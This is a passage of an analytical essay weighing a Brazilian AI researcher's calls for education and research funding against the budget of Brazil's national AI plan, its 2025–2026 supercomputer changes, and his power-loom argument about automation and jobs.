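In 2023 he told Revista da CGU why that is hard. He said large foreign centres may receive 100 times as much money as Brazilian ones, though he gave no source for the figure, and have much better staff and equipment. Brazil has trained AI researchers for decades, but its grants are low and companies pay far more. Unlike in several other countries, years spent on a master's or doctorate also don't count towards length of service. Carvalho has an interest in this argument because he directs a research centre, but he is not alone in complaining about grants. Academia Brasileira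 de Ciências' *Recomendações para o avanço da inteligência artificial no Brasil* (2023), which he helped to draft with 15 others, describes the same drain of students and professors. It also reports that Brazil produced fewer than 400 doctorates in computing in 2016, against about 1,800 a year in the United States.

In January 2026 Carvalho and colleagues wrote that Brazil still had too few trained people to meet its "enormous" demand. They cited the academy's 2023 report for this, so the statement shows that he still held the view but adds no new evidence for it.

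The argument about royalties has weakened since 2021 because capable open-weight models are now available. But someone still has to adapt these models to Brazilian needs and check that they work, which is a reason to train people.

### Does the plan favour machines over people?

The Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan (PBIA) helps show how far the government agrees with de Carvalho. The government presented it in July 2024, with a budget of R$23 billion (then about US$4.1 billion) to spend by 2028. President Lula stressed the need to depend less on large global firms, according to La Nación's *Brasil prevé invertir USD 4.000 millones en plan de inteligencia artificial*. The minutes of a July 2024 science council meeting, MCTI's *Ata de Reunião* (2025), also list economic competitiveness and responsible use as aims.

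Carvalho and the government fear much the same thing but differ over how to address it. In March 2025 Jornal da USP paraphrased him as saying that the plan supports infrastructure much more than research and training, and that research and training are the main reasons for advances in AI.

The plan's headings seem to prove him right. The ministry's slides, *Plano IA para o Bem de Todos* (2024), give R$5.79 billion to "infrastructure and development of AI" and R$1.15 billion to training. But the first heading also includes research. A table from the Brazilian government lists the budget for each of the plan's 54 main actions, which makes it possible to group them differently (sums in billions of reais):

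| What counts on each side | Infrastructure | Research and training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan's own headings | 5.79 | 1.15 | 5.0 |
| Computing and energy, against research and training | 3.54 | 2.02 | 1.8 |
| The same, plus data centres, a government cloud and school infrastructure on one side, and schemes to recruit and keep talent on the other | 7.10 | 2.72 | 2.6 |
| Computing and energy, against research, training, talent, AI software and a Portuguese language model | 3.54 | 4.11 | 0.9 |
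| Computing and energy, against research, training and talent, counting only grants from the national science fund | 2.75 | 1.15 | 2.4 |

Carvalho is right on most of these counts, but the ratio is about two to one rather than five to one. The exception depends mainly on how one classifies the R$1.1 billion for national data and a large language model in Portuguese. Building the model is research, but others will use the finished model as infrastructure.

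The last row is the best evidence for his criticism. All of that money comes from one fund and does not have to be repaid, so whatever is spent on a supercomputer cannot pay for doctorates. Moving the fund's grants for software and the language model to the research side would raise its total to R$1.90 billion, still less than R$2.75 billion.

None of the rows includes the largest item, R$9.1 billion for AI projects in industry. *Brazil's Artificial Intelligence Plan (PBIA) of 2024* (Johansson Neto, Farias da Costa and Gaspar, 2024) explains that this money comes through programmes of the national development bank. MCTI's *Plano IA para o Bem de Todos* lists R$12.72 billion, more than half of the plan, as credit, so the government could not simply have given that money to universities.

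Johansson Neto and colleagues sorted the actions by purpose and got a similar result. Computing and electricity receive 22% of the money and education 11%, where "education" includes support for research and keeping talent. (Their categories add up to nearly R$2 billion more than the total they give, so the percentages are approximate.)

The government may not have chosen badly, since a researcher without computing power cannot train a large model and may emigrate for that reason as readily as for a better salary. In 2021 Carvalho wrote that better technology for collecting, storing, transmitting and processing data was one of the main reasons for AI's growth, perhaps the main one, which fits badly with the remark reported in 2025. *Plano de Inteligência Artificial da Sociedade Brasileira de Computação* (Paes, Silva and colleagues, 2024), the computer society's own proposal, which he co-wrote,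 calls for powerful computers that researchers across the country can share. His disagreement with the government is therefore about how much to spend on computing relative to research and training.

The best argument for de Carvalho's side is that buying computers won't end Brazil's dependence on foreign technology. Romes Heriberto de Araújo, a software engineering professor, told Strickland and Borges (2026), in *Infraestrutura ainda é desafio para soberania digital*, that Brazil needs data centres but will still import the chips inside them. He called total self-sufficiency an illusion. The sovereignty he thinks possible consists of models adapted to Portuguese, national control of data, the ability to audit and regulate, and skilled people. A good researcher can also train others for decades, much longer than the few years it takes a supercomputer to go out of date.

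The R$1.15 billion training budget is small for what Carvalho wants it to achieve. Paes and colleagues propose basic AI literacy for at least half the population in the medium term and for everyone eventually. Brazil has more than 200 million people, so the budget comes to less than R$6 per person over five years. Schools and universities have other budgets, but the plan alone cannot pay for training on that scale.

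### What had changed by late 2026

All these figures are for promised spending. Senado Federal's *Plano de Trabalho* (2025), an evaluation by the Senate's science committee, found no published table of what the government had authorised and spent each year, and no public dashboard linking the spending to targets. No later total seems to be public either. One set of ministry slides, also titled *Plano IA para o Bem de Todos*, gives the same sums for 2025–29 instead of 2024–28, which suggests the plan has slipped by a year.

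The supercomputer is the part of the plan that has changed most. When the final text came out in June 2025, the aim was still to have one of the world's five most powerful machines, according to LNCC's *Final Version* (2025). On 12 August 2026, Jornal de Brasília's *Lula muda planos e deve gastar R$ 2 bi em dois supercomputadores* (2026) reported that Lula now intended to buy two, one American and one Chinese. Eight days later the government announced a R$2.5 billion package, including R$1 billion for a supercomputer in the north-eastern state of Rio Grande do Norte and over R$1.3 billion for advanced computing and chips, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo anuncia R$ 2,5 bi para IA, com supercomputador no RN* (2026). Diário de Notícias' *Brasil anuncia pacote de 375 milhões para desenvolver IA e supercomputador* puts the package at R$2.2 billion. The goal is now a place in the top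 ten, according to InfoMoney's *Brasil terá supercomputador entre os 10 maiores do mundo* (2026). In September the government still had to buy the machine through a competitive tender.

More than 90% of the August package goes to computing and chips, based on the larger figure. Training is part of a partnership with Chinese companies, which Diário de Notícias names as Huawei and iFlytek, that also covers language models for Portuguese. Carvalho might welcome the courses, but Brazil would still depend on its suppliers to teach it AI.

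The Senate committee's evaluation gives him some support. The committee found that Brazil has a strong academic base in AI but too few public servants who understand the subject, and no continuous national programme to train them. It also found that the government had not worked out where all the new equipment would go, who would share it and who would pay to run it in the long term, and warned that some of it could be underused.

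In November the government issued national guidelines on AI in education and gave schools and universities a year to adapt, according to Agência Gov's *Governo do Brasil estabelece diretrizes para uso responsável da IA na educação* (2026). The guidelines set rules for using AI but don't settle who will pay to train the teachers.

The plan includes a national centre for algorithmic transparency and trustworthy AI, which is close to Carvalho's idea of responsible AI. The Federal University of Minas Gerais will set up the centre, which will work on explaining and auditing AI systems and assessing their risks. Its budget is R$40 million, less than 0.2% of the plan's total.

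### The power loom

Carvalho's case for training is also about jobs. In 2021 he was fairly optimistic about them, writing that AI could take over dangerous and monotonous tasks and leave people with more interesting work and more free time. His example was the power loom in the nineteenth-century United States, which let one person produce 50 times as much cloth and reduced the number of people needed for weaving by 98%. But cloth became cheaper, more people could buy it, and new jobs appeared in trades such as cutting and sewing.

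He cites no source for the figure of 50. The 98% follows from it, because a weaver who makes 50 times as much cloth needs one fiftieth of the labour, or 2%, for each length. The 98% would equal the share of weavers who lost their jobs only if people went on buying the same amount of cloth.

Suppose 1,000 weavers made all the cloth before the new looms arrived. The number of weavers afterwards depends on demand:

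- If demand stays the same, 20 weavers are enough.
- If it grows tenfold, there is work for 200.
- If it grows 50-fold, all 1,000 keep their jobs.

A 50-fold increase is a lot to expect. If the price of cloth also fell to a fiftieth, buyers would only have to spend the same total as before. But cotton and machinery also cost money, so the price would probably fall by less. If it fell to a fifth, buyers would have to spend ten times as much.

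Carvalho says that other work appeared, not that weaving jobs held steady. That is easier to believe, but he gives no figures for how much work appeared or how soon, and the example doesn't show whether the weavers themselves got the new jobs. He adds that the Industrial Revolution allowed the working day to fall from between 10 and 16 hours to 8. Machines made shorter days possible, but workers also had to fight for them.

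The academy's 2023 report is gloomier. It accepts that nineteenth-century inventions soon created work for the people they displaced, but says the present change is different because the well-paid jobs go to highly educated specialists, while everyone else moves into worse jobs that AI and robots may later take as well. Carvalho was one of 16 drafters and may not have written that passage, but it directly challenges his comparison with the loom, since people could move from weaving to sewing only because the loom could not sew.

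### Is training enough?

By March 2025 Carvalho sounded more worried. He told Jornal da USP that companies compete globally, partly on the productivity of their workers, so a country that does not train its workforce will lose competitiveness and then jobs. He also feared a "professional chasm" within Brazil, in which only part of the population gets the opportunities that AI creates. He wanted training in every field, so that people outside technology would also know how to use AI.

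His 2025 warnings fit with the loom example if the example is about how new work can appear when a product gets cheaper, and the warnings are about who gets that work. A weaver who cannot sew doesn't benefit from a boom in sewing, and the boom may happen in another country. Training is supposed to help people, and Brazil as a whole, get the new work.

However, training that makes workers more productive can also reduce the number a company needs, as the loom did. A company whose staff become twice as productive needs half as many of them unless it sells twice as much. Carvalho would presumably answer that a more productive Brazilian company can take customers from its foreign rivals. That works for Brazil but can't work for every country at once. If AI reduces the need for human labour everywhere, better training affects who keeps the remaining jobs but does little to create more.

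Carvalho said that AI could benefit society as a whole "only with massive investment in education and research." He treats this investment as necessary but does not claim that it would be enough.

A lack of skills would be a poor explanation for job losses if trained people lost their jobs as fast as untrained ones, or if employment fell in countries with excellent schools as their companies adopted AI. The academy already warned in its report that soon only very highly qualified programmers might still have work, even though programmers in general are trained.

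Emigration would also weaken the case for spending on training. If Brazil trains more specialists and most of them leave, they and their foreign employers benefit, but the shortage at home remains. Carvalho's complaints about grants and salaries suggest this is a real possibility. The plan's R$600 million for keeping talent may therefore matter as much as its courses.

The fairest test of Carvalho's view would be to fill places on oversubscribed AI courses by lottery, then compare the pay and employment of winners and losers a few years later. Without a lottery, the later success of people who took a course would be weak evidence that the training worked, because those who sign up are probably more ambitious than those who don't. Equal pay and employment in both groups would count against Carvalho's view. The plan sets aside R$150 million for professional training in AI, more than enough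 to run such a test.
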